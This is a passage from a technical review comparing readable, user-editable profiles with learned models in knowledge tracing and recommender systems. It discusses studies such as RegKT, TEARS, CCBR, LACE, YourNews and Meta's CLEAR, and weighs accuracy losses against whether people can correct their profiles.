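One pupil correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers. The fine-tuned model's estimate fell to 50% after the second answer and rose to 85% after the third. A teacher would struggle to tell whether such an estimate needed correcting, because it might change sharply after one more question. The classic Bayesian model's estimate cannot fall after a correct answer, as long as pupils who have mastered the skill are more likely to answer correctly than those who have not.

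However, 41% is not a good result for the network either. Hooshyar and colleagues tested only one language model, and gave it exercise numbers and skill names but not the questions, so it could not use its main advantage. Fine-tuning the language model took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while the network trained in under a minute on a cheaper one.

### Adding readable parts to a network

Some hybrid models keep the network and add something that teachers can read. Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *RegKT*, borrow from item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each pupil an ability θ and each exercise a difficulty b, and predicts:

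chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty of the exercise has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, argue that the original network already does something similar, with a hidden state that is a set of changing abilities and output weights that describe how much each exercise draws on them. These abilities have no names, however. Vie and Kashima also found that a simpler output stage could predict better.

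RegKT adds one that does. Girard and colleagues first fit an item response model to the training pupils. They then train a deep knowledge tracing network with an extra output, v, which estimates the pupil's ability from the hidden state. The training minimises:

prediction error + ε × (difference between the final v and θ)

A larger ε keeps the network closer to the simple model. These are the AUC scores on the three real data sets:

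| Data | Item response model | Deep knowledge tracing | RegKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.656 | 0.879 | 0.889 |
| RoboMission | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.838 |
| ASSISTments | 0.666 | 0.741 | 0.772 |

A readable model can lose a lot of accuracy if it is too simple. The item response model, which gives each pupil a single ability that never changes, scores more than 0.2 below the network on fractions. RegKT was slightly more accurate than the network alone, probably because the penalty makes it less likely to fit noise in small data sets.

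But a teacher who changes v will not change any prediction, because the network calculates v and the chances of success separately, both from the hidden state. Developers could instead move the hidden state in the direction that lowers v, much as critiquing moves a user's vector. Girard and colleagues did not test this, and it could affect exercises that the teacher did not want to change.

Responsible-DKT, the system described in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses readable rules in its predictions. Two right answers in a row on a skill trigger a "mastered" rule, and three wrong answers trigger a "not mastered" rule. Each prediction combines any active rule with the output of a recurrent network and an average of the vectors for the pupil's earlier answers on that skill. Training normally determines each rule's weight, but developers can set a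 fixed weight instead.

On data from 167 sixth-graders in Estonia, Responsible-DKT had an AUC of 0.89, against 0.80 for ordinary deep knowledge tracing. With a tenth of the training data, it scored 0.88 against 0.76. The gains are large, but the test set contained only 30 pupils, and Hooshyar and colleagues (2026) did not test a Bayesian model or any of the newer networks. It is also unclear how much the two mastery rules contributed. A version without the rules scored 0.78, but it seems to have also lacked the averages, which the system mainly relied on according to the researchers' own analysis.

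A teacher could see when a rule had affected a prediction, and could ask the developers to require three right answers for mastery instead of two, but that change would apply to every pupil. If a girl's brother had done her homework, the teacher would need a way to switch off the "mastered" rule for her alone. Even then, his answers would raise her predicted chance of success through the network and the averages.

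### Language bottleneck models

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system with two language models. The first, the encoder, writes a short summary of a pupil's knowledge based on their answers. The second, the decoder, reads the summary and a new question, and predicts whether the pupil will answer correctly. The decoder has no other information about the pupil, so if a teacher edits the summary, the prediction relies only on the edited version.

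Writing an accurate description of a pupil is harder than using one to predict the pupil's answers. Berthon and van der Schaar simulated pupils with known skills and misconceptions, such as failing every calculation that involves a 6. GPT-4o predicted 98% of the answers correctly when given a true description of the pupil, and 80% when it had to write the description from the pupil's earlier answers.

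During training, the encoder wrote several summaries of each pupil, and the decoder made predictions from each one. The training reinforced the summaries that led to better predictions than the others. After training on 800 simulated pupils, a mid-sized open model wrote more useful summaries than GPT-4o, especially for pupils with several misconceptions.

The data on real pupils came from single sessions in two maths datasets, Eedi and XES3G5M. The table includes NeuralCDM, a neural network that estimates a pupil's proficiency in each named concept.

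| Model | What a teacher can read | Eedi accuracy | Eedi AUC | XES3G5M accuracy | XES3G5M AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKT | Predictions only | 72% | 0.66 | 87% | 0.68 |
| NeuralCDM | Proficiency scores | 66% | 0.67 | 85% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 with the full history | Predictions only | 71% | – | 81% | – |
| GPT-5 as encoder and decoder | Summary | 68% | – | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 encoder, trained decoder | Summary | 70% | 0.73 | 83% | 0.76 |

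With the bottleneck, GPT-5 lost three percentage points of accuracy on Eedi and five on XES3G5M, but none on the simulated pupils. Allowing longer summaries reduced the loss in a separate test with GPT-4o. With a trained decoder, the written summaries gave a higher AUC on Eedi than any of the 14 specialised models in the comparison. On XES3G5M, NeuralCDM's readable scores did better. Accuracy is a poor measure on XES3G5M because pupils got 85% of the questions right, so always predicting a correct answer would have been more accurate than every version of GPT-5 in the table. The data sets were also small, with 623 and 996 pupils, which puts networks that learn only from pupils' answers at a disadvantage.

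A summary can support good predictions even when it is partly wrong about the pupil. One simulated pupil had mastered subtraction but made mistakes with negative numbers and with any calculation involving a 6. The summary listed subtraction as a weakness, "especially with negative results", and mentioned trouble with multiplying by 6 or 7. NeuralCDM gave the same pupil a score of 0.53 for subtraction, with no indication of why. Despite its errors, the summary gives a teacher something specific to check.

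In the experiment closest to a teacher's correction, Berthon and van der Schaar hid a simulated pupil's answers on one of four skills from the encoder. When they added a sentence to the summary saying whether the pupil had mastered that skill, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.1%. If a quarter of the test questions were about the hidden skill, and the sentence affected only those, accuracy on them would have risen by about 17 points.

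That is a substantial effect for one sentence, but the sentence came from the simulation, so it was always true, and it added information the summary lacked without contradicting anything. A teacher who writes "her brother did the fractions homework" is disputing evidence that the encoder has already used. The teacher's note would also disappear when the encoder generated a new summary, unless the system included the note in the encoder's input, which the design allows.

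## How much accuracy readable profiles lose in recommender systems

In a comparison published in July 2026, the best film recommender that used a readable profile came within 3% of the best learned model. In music, the gap was 17%. Tutoring programs can start from a course's list of skills, but to describe taste, researchers have tried tags, then concepts, and most recently ordinary prose.

### Profiles made of tags

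Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan asked in 2019 how much accuracy a recommender would have to lose to become transparent and scrutable. Their system described each user with film tags such as "science fiction" or "twist ending". Each tag's weight was the user's average rating of the films with that tag, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Few people like or dislike a whole genre, so the system also gave weights to pairs of tags. Suppose a viewer rates three science fiction films set on Earth at −0.8, −0.6 and −0.6, and two about space exploration at 0.4 and 0.6. The weight for science fiction is the average of all five ratings, −0.2. The weight for the pair "science fiction and space exploration" is the average rating of the two space films minus the weight for science fiction, or 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. A new science fiction film about space exploration gets both weights, for a total of 0.5. The profile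 would read "You don't like science fiction movies unless they are about space exploration."

In this design, a user can replace the estimated weight with a fixed value such as −1, regardless of their ratings. Ruth could therefore cancel the effect of nine horror films in one step, whereas with matrix factorisation she had to dislike nine more.

When nobody edited the profiles, the system performed about as well as traditional collaborative filtering, though films were a favourable case because people had already tagged them in great detail. The method also treats every tag on a film as equally apt, so a thriller with one joke counts as much towards "funny" as a farce if both have that tag.

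### Concepts with hidden vectors

*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) describes LACE, a system that recommends scientific papers and talks by analysing their text, so the items don't need tags. LACE compares the sentences in a user's saved documents with a large inventory of concepts and puts the closest matches in the profile. A researcher's profile might include "sentiment analysis" and "passage retrieval".

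Behind each concept is a vector that the user does not see. LACE matches the sentences in the saved documents to the concepts and computes a weighted average for each concept i:

vᵢ = Σⱼ Qⱼᵢsⱼ / Σⱼ Qⱼᵢ

Here sⱼ is the vector for sentence j, and Qⱼᵢ is how much of that sentence LACE assigns to the concept. "Sentiment analysis" therefore has a different vector for each researcher. LACE ranks a new document by comparing its sentences with the 20% of the user's concept vectors that best fit the document.

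These NDCG@20 scores are for documents that other users had already saved. The two CiteULike collections contain papers that researchers saved to personal libraries.

| Model | CiteULike-A | CiteULike-T | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.073 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.168 | 0.166 | 0.065 |
| LACE | 0.089 | 0.084 | 0.037 |
| LACE reordering the top 100 from matrix factorisation | 0.249 | 0.197 | 0.125 |

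On its own, LACE was about half as accurate as matrix factorisation. Using LACE to reorder matrix factorisation's top 100 papers worked best, but then the user can edit only the LACE profile. Adding a concept to that profile cannot bring in a paper that matrix factorisation left out of its top 100.

The results were different for documents that nobody had saved before, for which matrix factorisation has no vectors. On CiteULike-A, LACE scored 0.294 for these documents and the best alternative scored 0.263. That alternative compared each new document with the user's saved ones and had no concept profile, so using a readable profile did not reduce accuracy in this case.

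However, much of LACE's accuracy comes from the hidden vectors. When Mysore and colleagues replaced them with vectors for the concept names alone, the score for new documents fell from 0.294 to 0.127 on CiteULike-A and from 0.179 to 0.099 on TED talks. They say they made the profile readable to give users control, and were not trying to make the whole model transparent. A user can exclude "sentiment analysis" from the ranking, but cannot tell from the name which sentences shaped its vector.

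In a user study of LACE, 20 computer science researchers adjusted their recommendations. NDCG@5, calculated from the papers they saved as relevant, rose from 0.51 to 0.75 with LACE. It rose from 0.48 to 0.68 with a simpler system that only let participants exclude papers from their history. The study supports giving people control, but it doesn't establish that concepts are a better way to do so, because the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

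### Combining text with a learned vector

*TEARS* implements the proposal by Radlinski and colleagues to base recommendations on a text profile, and reports that using text alone usually loses a good deal of accuracy. Its main design therefore combines the text with a learned vector.

GPT-4-turbo or Llama 3.1 first writes a profile, typically of about 170 to 180 words, from up to 50 of a person's ratings. The instructions tell it to leave out titles and ratings. A text encoder, built on a small language model called T5, turns the profile into a vector. A second encoder, taken from an existing recommender such as RecVAE, turns the ratings into another vector. The system mixes them:

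z = α × z(text) + (1 − α) × z(ratings)

A shared decoder then uses z to score every item. The recommendations depend only on the profile when α is 1 and only on the ratings when α is 0.

Mixing two vectors makes sense only if their numbers mean roughly the same things, so training includes an alignment loss. For each number in its vector, an encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ. If σ is a standard deviation, the loss is:

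‖μ(text) − μ(ratings)‖² + ‖σ(text) − σ(ratings)‖²

This is the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The ratings encoder stays fixed, so the text encoder must learn to match it. Training also rewards accurate predictions from the text, the ratings and an equal mixture of the two.

The table gives Recall@20 for two film collections and one book collection. Ranges cover the profiles written by the two language models.

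| Model | MovieLens-1M | Netflix | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone, without a learned encoder | 0.259–0.267 | 0.452–0.465 | 0.143–0.145 |
| Genre counts alone | 0.276 | 0.471 | 0.153 |
| RecVAE | 0.300 | 0.515 | 0.171 |
| Text alone, after alignment with RecVAE | 0.293–0.307 | 0.471–0.483 | 0.150–0.152 |
| Mixture of text and RecVAE | 0.307–0.319 | 0.517–0.518 | 0.173–0.175 |

The genre counts are the share of a person's liked items in each genre. Without alignment, they beat the text profiles on all three collections. The text profiles describe plots and themes as well as genres, but the text encoder did not turn that detail into better recommendations. For some services, a list such as "drama 40%, comedy 25%" may be easier to correct and more accurate than a paragraph.

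Aligning the text encoder with learned user vectors recovered much of the loss. Text alone then did about as well as RecVAE on MovieLens-1M, and the better of the two versions was 6% behind RecVAE on Netflix and 11% behind on Goodbooks. Text profiles normally have a weak training signal, and a learned vector for the same person gives the text encoder a much more detailed target.

The mixture beat RecVAE everywhere, but this may be because it had more information, not because its profiles were readable. RecVAE saw only ratings, while the language models that wrote the profiles also used titles, genres and general knowledge about films and books. A learned model with the same information might improve just as much. The MovieLens test also included only 250 people. The researchers trained each model five times, which accounts for chance variation in training but not in who was in the test.

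### The mixing weight

To measure control, the researchers had GPT-4-turbo rewrite each profile so that the person's favourite and least favourite genres swapped places. They then used a version of NDCG to measure how far each genre moved in the top 20. These results are for MovieLens-1M, using a learned model called MacridVAE in place of RecVAE:

| α | NDCG@50 before the edit | Rise of the new favourite genre | Fall of the old favourite |
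|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ratings only) | 0.266 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1 (text only) | 0.273 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Moving from an equal mixture to text alone nearly doubles the effect of an edit and lowers accuracy by about 8%. The accuracy scores come from a single training run, while the measures of control are averages over five runs.

A company that chose α for accuracy alone would often give the text much less weight. With RecVAE and GPT-4-turbo's profiles, accuracy was highest at α = 0.16 on both Netflix and Goodbooks. At that setting, an edit moves the mixed vector only 16% as far as it moves the text vector. On Netflix, the version that narrowly beats RecVAE therefore probably responds little to edits, while the text-only version, which responds most, is about 9% less accurate than RecVAE. Advertising the accuracy of one setting alongside the control offered by another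 would be misleading.

However, better training can improve both accuracy and correctability. In a separate comparison on MovieLens-1M, adding the alignment loss raised the NDCG@50 of text alone from 0.251 to 0.273. It also increased how much the new favourite genre rose after an edit, from 0.41 to 0.74.

### Profiles written from pictures and sound

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* presents CCBR, which ranks items from the text profile alone in its main tests. It works in five steps:

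1. A model describes each item from a photograph, a film trailer or a piece of music, without seeing its title or artist.
2. A language model combines the descriptions of everything in the user's history into one profile.
3. A text encoder learns to predict from the profile which tags are common in that history.
4. Further training moves the profile's vector closer to the one that an existing collaborative filtering model computed for the same user.
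5. A copy of that model's decoder, adjusted to work with text, ranks the catalogue.

The fourth step uses a contrastive loss. If tᵢ is the text vector for user i and cⱼ is the collaborative filtering vector for user j, the loss is:

−log [exp(tᵢ · cᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(tᵢ · cⱼ / τ)]

The loss is small when a person's text vector matches their own collaborative filtering vector much better than it matches anyone else's. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss penalises close matches with other people's vectors.

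CCBR can also replace the profile's vector with an average of vectors for the items in the user's history. The researchers say this makes recommendations more accurate, but it would let the history influence recommendations without going through the profile.

The researchers tested whether the profile matters by having a language model make one change to it at a time. A remove-one edit deletes every reference to an attribute, such as horror, and an add-one edit inserts a single mention of a missing attribute. The effect of an edit is the change in the share of the top 20 with that attribute. If removing horror from Ruth's profile reduced the number of horror films in her top 20 from four to one, the effect would be 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15.

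Removing a genre clearly reduced its share of the film recommendations. Adding one increased its share, though much more for some genres than others. Both kinds of edit had larger effects than in TEARS. Drama was hard to add or remove because about half the films in the catalogue have that label. In the clothing test, edits that mentioned rare types of product had almost no effect.

Changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" was less reliable. It consistently reduced the share of horror and other targeted genres only after the researchers retrained the system on profiles that included dislikes. Without that retraining, Ruth would do better to delete horror from her profile than to say she dislikes it.

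### Whether the loss is significant

The researchers say that CCBR "does not significantly deteriorate the recommendation performance" of several popular models. One of these is EASE, a simple linear model that predicts what people will choose from the other items in their history. These are the NDCG@100 scores:

| Model | Films | Clothing | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 0.491 | 0.262 | 0.452 |
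| CCBR built on EASE | 0.463 | 0.221 | 0.327 |
| Loss | 6% | 16% | 28% |
| CCBR with a stronger text encoder | 0.466 | 0.243 | 0.378 |
| Loss | 5% | 7% | 16% |

If "significantly" means statistically significant, the claim has no support, because the researchers ran no significance tests on these scores, saying that repeating the whole process would have taken too much computing time. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, since the music test had 5,000 users and CCBR scored lower than all seven of the main learned models.

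If the word means "by much", the claim is reasonable for films but wrong for music. The 28% loss for music is large, and *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* acknowledges that the gap is most notable there.

The loss also depends on which learned model CCBR is compared with. On music, CCBR scored between 0.313 and 0.338 in the main tests, whichever model it was built on. The learned models scored between 0.363 and 0.462 on their own, so the loss ranged from 9% to 32%. CCBR can also score higher than a weak model. On films, it raised the score of a neural recommender called NeuMF from 0.449 to 0.463, but EASE scored 0.491 without any profile.

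A service deciding whether to adopt readable profiles should compare the best system of each kind:

| Best result | Films | Clothing | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.515 | 0.270 | 0.462 |
| CCBR | 0.501 | 0.250 | 0.383 |
| Loss | 3% | 7% | 17% |

### Why music costs more than films

Catalogue size cannot fully explain why CCBR lost more accuracy in some domains than in others. The music catalogue had 31,046 songs, compared with 11,355 films, and a phrase such as "melancholy acoustic songs" might fit hundreds of songs without indicating which ones a listener would choose. But the clothing catalogue had only 1,943 items, and CCBR lost more accuracy there than on films.

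CCBR probably also loses accuracy on music because it hides titles and artists from the models that write its profiles. Someone who plays three songs by a band will often play a fourth. EASE can learn this from listening records without the band's name, while CCBR has only a description of how the songs sound. A profile that named favourite artists would be just as readable, and might be easier to correct, so some of the loss on music may come from this design choice rather than from readability. Clothing has a similar problem, because a photograph doesn't show whether a coat is comfortable or fits well.

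Part of the loss also came from how CCBR encodes its profiles. The stronger encoder closed about two-fifths of the accuracy gap with EASE on music, using profiles written by the same method. The profiles must therefore have contained useful information that the original encoder and its training failed to extract.

Popularity may also affect how much accuracy is lost. On TED talks, recommending the most popular ones beat matrix factorisation. When most people choose the same items, a user model improves accuracy less, so there is less to lose by making it readable. This could help explain the small losses on films, but none of these studies tested it directly.

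### Long and short histories

Learned models gain more than text profiles from a long rating history. *TEARS* tested 78 Netflix users with more than 100 ratings each, using profiles written from 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of those ratings. More ratings made the learned models more accurate but made recommendations from text alone worse. The paper suggests that the language model may have written vaguer profiles when it had more films to cover.

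That test was small, but it suggests that the main results may overstate how well text profiles would work for large services. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the learned models the same ratings that the profile writer saw, at most 50. Meta's sequence models use much longer histories, and summarising those in 200 words would probably lose more accuracy, though a profile could also be longer or draw on different parts of the history at different times.

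The most favourable results for text come from very short histories. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*, trained a language model to write profiles that lead to good recommendations. Their system, LangPTune, writes two profiles of the same person, ranks the catalogue with each, and checks which ranking better predicts the person's next choice. It then makes the better profile more likely:

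new probability ∝ old probability × exp(ηU)

U is the quality of the ranking, and η sets how far each round of training can move the model that writes the profiles. If η is 5 and two equally likely profiles have ranking qualities of 0.6 and 0.4, an ideal update would change their relative probabilities to 73% and 27%. Limiting the size of each change also helps keep the profiles readable. Between rounds, LangPTune trains the embedding model that matches profiles to items.

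This training made recommendations much more accurate than those from an untrained profile writer, and often about as accurate as those from conventional embedding models. But each person's history contained only four films or books, which gives a learned model little data to learn from. The profile writer was also given item descriptions and reviews, so it had more information than a model that learns only from people's choices.

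Training the writer and the reader together also makes leakage possible. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 and crowdworkers to check whether the trained profiles were still easy to interpret. A profile could pass that check and still leak, because a hidden signal doesn't necessarily make a sentence harder to understand.

People with no history have the most to gain from text, because collaborative filtering has no data about them. If Ruth opened a new account, CCBR could rank the catalogue from a sentence she typed, such as "character dramas and science fiction".

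## Whether people find the errors in their profiles and improve them

When researchers ask people to check a readable profile, most can point out wrong entries, but correcting the profile is harder. In several experiments with news readers, people's edits made the recommendations worse or failed to improve them, while studies of film and scientific paper recommendations found that user control helped.

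### Ten students and a news profile

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, by Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, reports the best-known negative result, from a 2007 experiment at the University of Pittsburgh. The experiment tested YourNews, which recommended articles by comparing their words with up to 100 keywords from articles the user had already opened. Users could see these keywords, remove any with a click, and add their own. The list of articles updated immediately after each change.

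Ten graduate students acted as information analysts and used two versions of YourNews, one that let them see and edit their profiles and one that hid the profiles. Each student researched school shootings with one version and food contamination with the other, in two sessions no more than about a week apart. Annotators judged which articles were relevant.

In the second session, on average more than 90% of the top recommendations were relevant in the version with the hidden profile. The editable version did significantly worse. These are the results for each person who used it:

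| Topic | Keywords added | Keywords removed | Relevant articles in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| School shootings | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| School shootings | 3 | 4 | 84% |
| School shootings | 1 | 15 | 30% |
| Food contamination | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 67% |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 61% |
| Food contamination | 4 | 5 | 61% |
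| Food contamination | 1 | 4 | 52% |

People who edited their profiles more got worse recommendations, and removing keywords seemed to do more harm than adding them. Ahn and colleagues estimated that one removal was about as harmful as four additions, but with only five people per topic, that estimate is very uncertain.

The table alone can't show that the edits caused the harm, since people with poor recommendations have more reason to edit. The student who removed 15 keywords already had poor results early in the second session. However, the researchers assigned the two versions at random, and the two students with the worst results did well on their other topic with the hidden profile (95% and 79%). The two who changed nothing also did about as well as people who couldn't see their profiles, so showing the profile probably didn't cause the harm by itself.

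Students' reports covered fewer of the main events when the students could edit their profiles. For food contamination, reports covered 60% of the main events with the editable profile and 75% without it. For school shootings, the figures were 71% and 78%. Many students complained that YourNews kept recommending stories they had already read, and Ahn and colleagues suggest that some removed keywords to push those stories down. Such an edit could be sensible and still lower the score, because a repeated story counted as relevant. But if the edits had made room for new stories, the reports should have covered more events.

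The students did not seem to notice the damage. They rated their experience with the editable version slightly higher, although the difference was not significant. But their enthusiasm for adding keywords fell between sessions, and many said that edits had less effect than they expected.

### Good profiles and bad ones

A 2004 study by Annika Waern had also found that editing could help or harm. According to Ahn and colleagues, users improved poor or incomplete profiles but usually damaged good ones. Waern's users saw the effect of an edit only when the next batch of news arrived. Ahn and colleagues had hoped that immediate results would let people learn from their mistakes, but concluded that people probably couldn't tell good recommendations from bad.

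Rudström and Waern, in *Can readers understand their profiles?*, similarly found that users' changes to profiles a program had learned did not improve the filtering, and that users' ratings of the profiles did not correlate with how well the profiles worked. However, letting users describe their interests at the start did help, and the benefit remained after the program had learned from their feedback. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, in *NewsMe*, tested another editable news profile and also advised caution, but this is weak confirmation because their study shares an author and a university with the YourNews study.

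These results are only limited evidence against symbolic models. If 95% of a profile's recommendations are already relevant, almost any change is more likely to hurt than help. Ruth's film profile is different because its strongest entry is false and she knows why. The YourNews study didn't plant an error like that in anyone's profile, so it tested whether people can improve a working profile, which is harder than removing an obvious mistake.

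People can also edit keywords well in some settings. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin in which a search engine suggested extra terms for a query. People who could see and change those terms performed 15% better. Unlike a search, which serves one need the person has in mind, a profile has to work for articles that haven't been written yet.

### When control helped

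A 2015 experiment by Maxwell Harper and colleagues gave people a simpler task. Users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by University of Minnesota researchers, adjusted how popular their recommended films should be. According to the summary in GroupLens' *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, users said the adjusted list fitted their preferences better and helped them more in finding something to watch. Most wanted more popular films, but a minority wanted more obscure ones, so no single setting would have suited everyone.

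This control had one meaning, and users could judge the result from the titles. But the evidence is users' own opinions of a list they had just adjusted. Those opinions may be unreliable, because people in the YourNews study tended to prefer the version they could edit even though it worked less well for them.

Users of MovieLens could also choose which algorithm made their recommendations. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues found that a quarter of them tried this. Most of those switched only a few times and then left the setting alone, which fits Kay's expectation that people want to have control but rarely use it.

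In their study of LACE, the paper recommender with editable concepts, Mysore and colleagues generated the first list of recommendations after participants had corrected their profiles. The gains over that list therefore came from later tuning and do not measure the effect of the corrections.

When tuning their profiles, participants mostly selected concepts to focus on or exclude, making 7.2 such selections on average and adding only 0.68 concepts. They could have been narrowing the list to one current project, which is useful but doesn't make the profile a more accurate description of the person. The study also had no group that received a second list without tuning, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the participants' choices.

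Even so, the contrast with YourNews is encouraging. The LACE participants worked on their own research interests, with phrases from their own field, and decided for themselves which papers were relevant. The YourNews readers worked on an assigned topic, with single words, and somebody else judged the results. Any of these differences could explain why the LACE participants did well and the YourNews readers did badly.

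### Errors in profiles that language models write

The largest recent check of readable profiles comes from Meta. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook in which a language model infers a person's interests from recent activity and shows some of them as short labels, such as "Reality TV". In the study, 393 users rated 7,261 of these labels, about 18 each. They called about 88.5% accurate, which leaves roughly two wrong labels per person.

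They also said why they rejected labels:

| Reason | Share of rejected labels |
|---|---|
| Had viewed the content without being interested in it | 41% |
| The interest was temporary | 29% |
| No personal interest | 21% |
| Other | about 9% |

In the first two groups, the system had usually recorded the behaviour correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. More viewing data might not fix such errors and could reinforce them, but a user can identify them in seconds. This is good evidence that people know things about themselves that their behaviour does not reveal.

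The 88.5% figure comes from users who rated labels because researchers asked them to. Many people who would reject a label in a survey will never open the settings page where it appears. The figure also covers only the interests that the system showed, and leaves out those it missed.

A user can find fewer mistakes in a profile because it leaves out more of their interests. CLEAR normally shows an inferred interest only if at least three events in the user's history support it. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues compared the filtered profiles with longer reference profiles written by a language model. The filter raised the share of the profiles' interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but it lowered the share of the reference's interests that appeared in the profiles from 46.2% to 28.7%.

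People may also be worse at noticing missing entries than wrong ones. When the LACE participants corrected their profiles, they deleted 5.15 concepts on average and added 1.25. Mysore and colleagues conclude that the profiles covered the participants' papers well enough but contained redundant or incorrect concepts. That may be right, but the numbers could also be explained by participants overlooking missing concepts more often than wrong ones. Researchers could test this by secretly deleting some correct entries, inserting an equal number of false ones, and counting how many deletions and insertions people notice.

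About 74% of the original LACE concepts were right according to the participants' corrections, a lower figure than Meta's. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers asked LACE participants to delete duplicates as well as errors, and to check the concepts against a set of papers, some of which the system had added automatically.

It is harder to tell what people are judging when a profile is a paragraph of prose. The Deezer listeners gave each text profile a single rating for how well it matched their taste. Sguerra and colleagues found that ratings depended on which language model had written the profile, even though all three models used the same listening data. Llama 3.2's profiles scored highest, but they were also the longest, at about 640 characters compared with 400 for Gemini's, so listeners may have been responding to detail or style as well as accuracy.

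Some listeners also recognised themselves in their profiles more readily than others. People with narrow tastes gave higher ratings, perhaps because 15 songs represent them better. Profiles based on more rap got lower ratings for all three models, even after the researchers controlled for how much rap the person usually played. A service that relied on users to report bad profiles would therefore get more complaints from some groups than from others, and the wording of the profiles might also influence those complaints.

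Few studies have followed people as they read a text profile, correct it and then use the system with the corrected profile. *SciNUP* (2025) observes that researchers usually treat recommendation performance as a proxy for the quality of a text profile. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) showed new controls to 19 people, but the controls were early prototypes and the aim was to gather design ideas.

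How long corrections take is also an open question. The LACE participants spent 20 to 25 minutes with each system, including time spent examining papers, and received a gift card. Radlinski and colleagues argue that people will bother only if the effort is minimal, and that long lists mixing broad and narrow keywords are too much work. Checking 18 labels is probably manageable, but checking the 100 keywords behind each YourNews topic probably isn't.

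### Learners who see their own model

Tutoring systems make it easier to check how well people know themselves, because a pupil's belief about her own ability can be tested. An open learner model is a model of the learner that the system shows to her. Mr Collins, a system that Susan Bull and Helen Pain described in 1995 in *Did I say what I think I said, and do you agree with me?*, also let students dispute the model.

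Mr Collins, a program that taught the placement of pronouns in Portuguese, kept two records for each rule, one of how confident the student was and another of how well the student's recent answers followed the rule. If the records differed, the student could ask the program to justify its assessment, argue for a change, or take a short test to prove the point. If the disagreement remained, the program kept both views.

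When a pupil disputes her profile, a test can settle whether she is right. Without one, a system that accepts every correction lets an overconfident pupil skip work she needs, and a system that accepts none ignores a pupil who did learn fractions over the summer.

Pupils' self-ratings need some kind of check because people are poor judges of their own abilities. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses from many fields and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their measured performance. Self-ratings therefore account for about 8% of the variation in performance, and a tutor that replaced its own estimates with them would usually get worse.

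Seeing the model may still help people learn. In *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment*, Antonija Mitrovic and Brent Martin (2007) showed students simple progress bars in a tutor for the database language SQL, which helped the less able students perform better. *Enhancing Learning Outcomes through Self-Regulated Learning Support with an Open Learner Model* (Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven, 2017) reports two classroom experiments with 302 American pupils, aged about 12 to 14, who were learning to solve equations.

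In Long and Aleven's first, smaller experiment, pupils who assessed themselves with the help of an open model learned more than those without one. The second experiment did not find this effect overall, and the open model helped only when pupils also shared control over which problems to do next. This may be because knowing you are weak at one kind of equation is more useful if you can choose to practise it.

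Neither pair of researchers let students overwrite the tutor's model of them. Their results support showing students the model, but leave open whether students' corrections would make it more accurate. The benefit also came from students reflecting on what to study, not from repairing the system, and film viewers have less to gain from such reflection.

### Three reasons an edit can fail

When an edit makes recommendations worse, the user may have been wrong about themselves, the profile's vocabulary may have been too coarse to express what they meant, or the interface may not have shown them what the edit did. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

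The researchers chose the topics in YourNews, so it can't show whether people know their own interests, although the news studies are often read as evidence that they don't. The students misjudged which words would find relevant articles, which depends on knowledge of the recommender and its collection. The strongest evidence that people misjudge themselves is about ability, and the evidence about taste is harder to interpret. For example, an Instagram user who rejects "celebrity gossip" as something they only viewed, then keeps viewing it, may be mistaken, embarrassed, or trying to stop.

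A coarse vocabulary can turn a reasonable wish into a harmful edit. YourNews scored articles by cosine similarity:

similarity = (p · a) / (‖p‖ ‖a‖)

where p holds the weights of the words in the profile and a holds those in the article. Suppose a reader's profile gives "coli" a weight of 3, "spinach" 3 and "farm" 1. One new article, about further spinach recalls, has weights of 2 for "spinach" and 1 for "recall". Another, about farm subsidies, has 2 for "farm" and 1 for "subsidy".

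| Profile | Spinach recall | Farm subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| After removing "spinach" | 0 | 0.28 |

The reader removed "spinach" because they had read the same spinach story five times. They wanted new facts about the outbreak, but the profile could not express "new", so the edit ranked the article they needed lower and an irrelevant one higher. Free text would let them write "only developments I haven't read about", though the recommender would still have to act on it.

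YourNews updated its list after every edit, so a delay can't be the whole explanation. But readers who see the order change still have to open articles to learn whether the list has improved. A preview of the articles an edit would add and remove would show readers that they would lose the spinach recall before they confirmed the edit. Previews can't help, however, if the profile has little effect on the ranking. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, a simulated edit in favour of crime moved crime titles up by only about 4 places out of 330.

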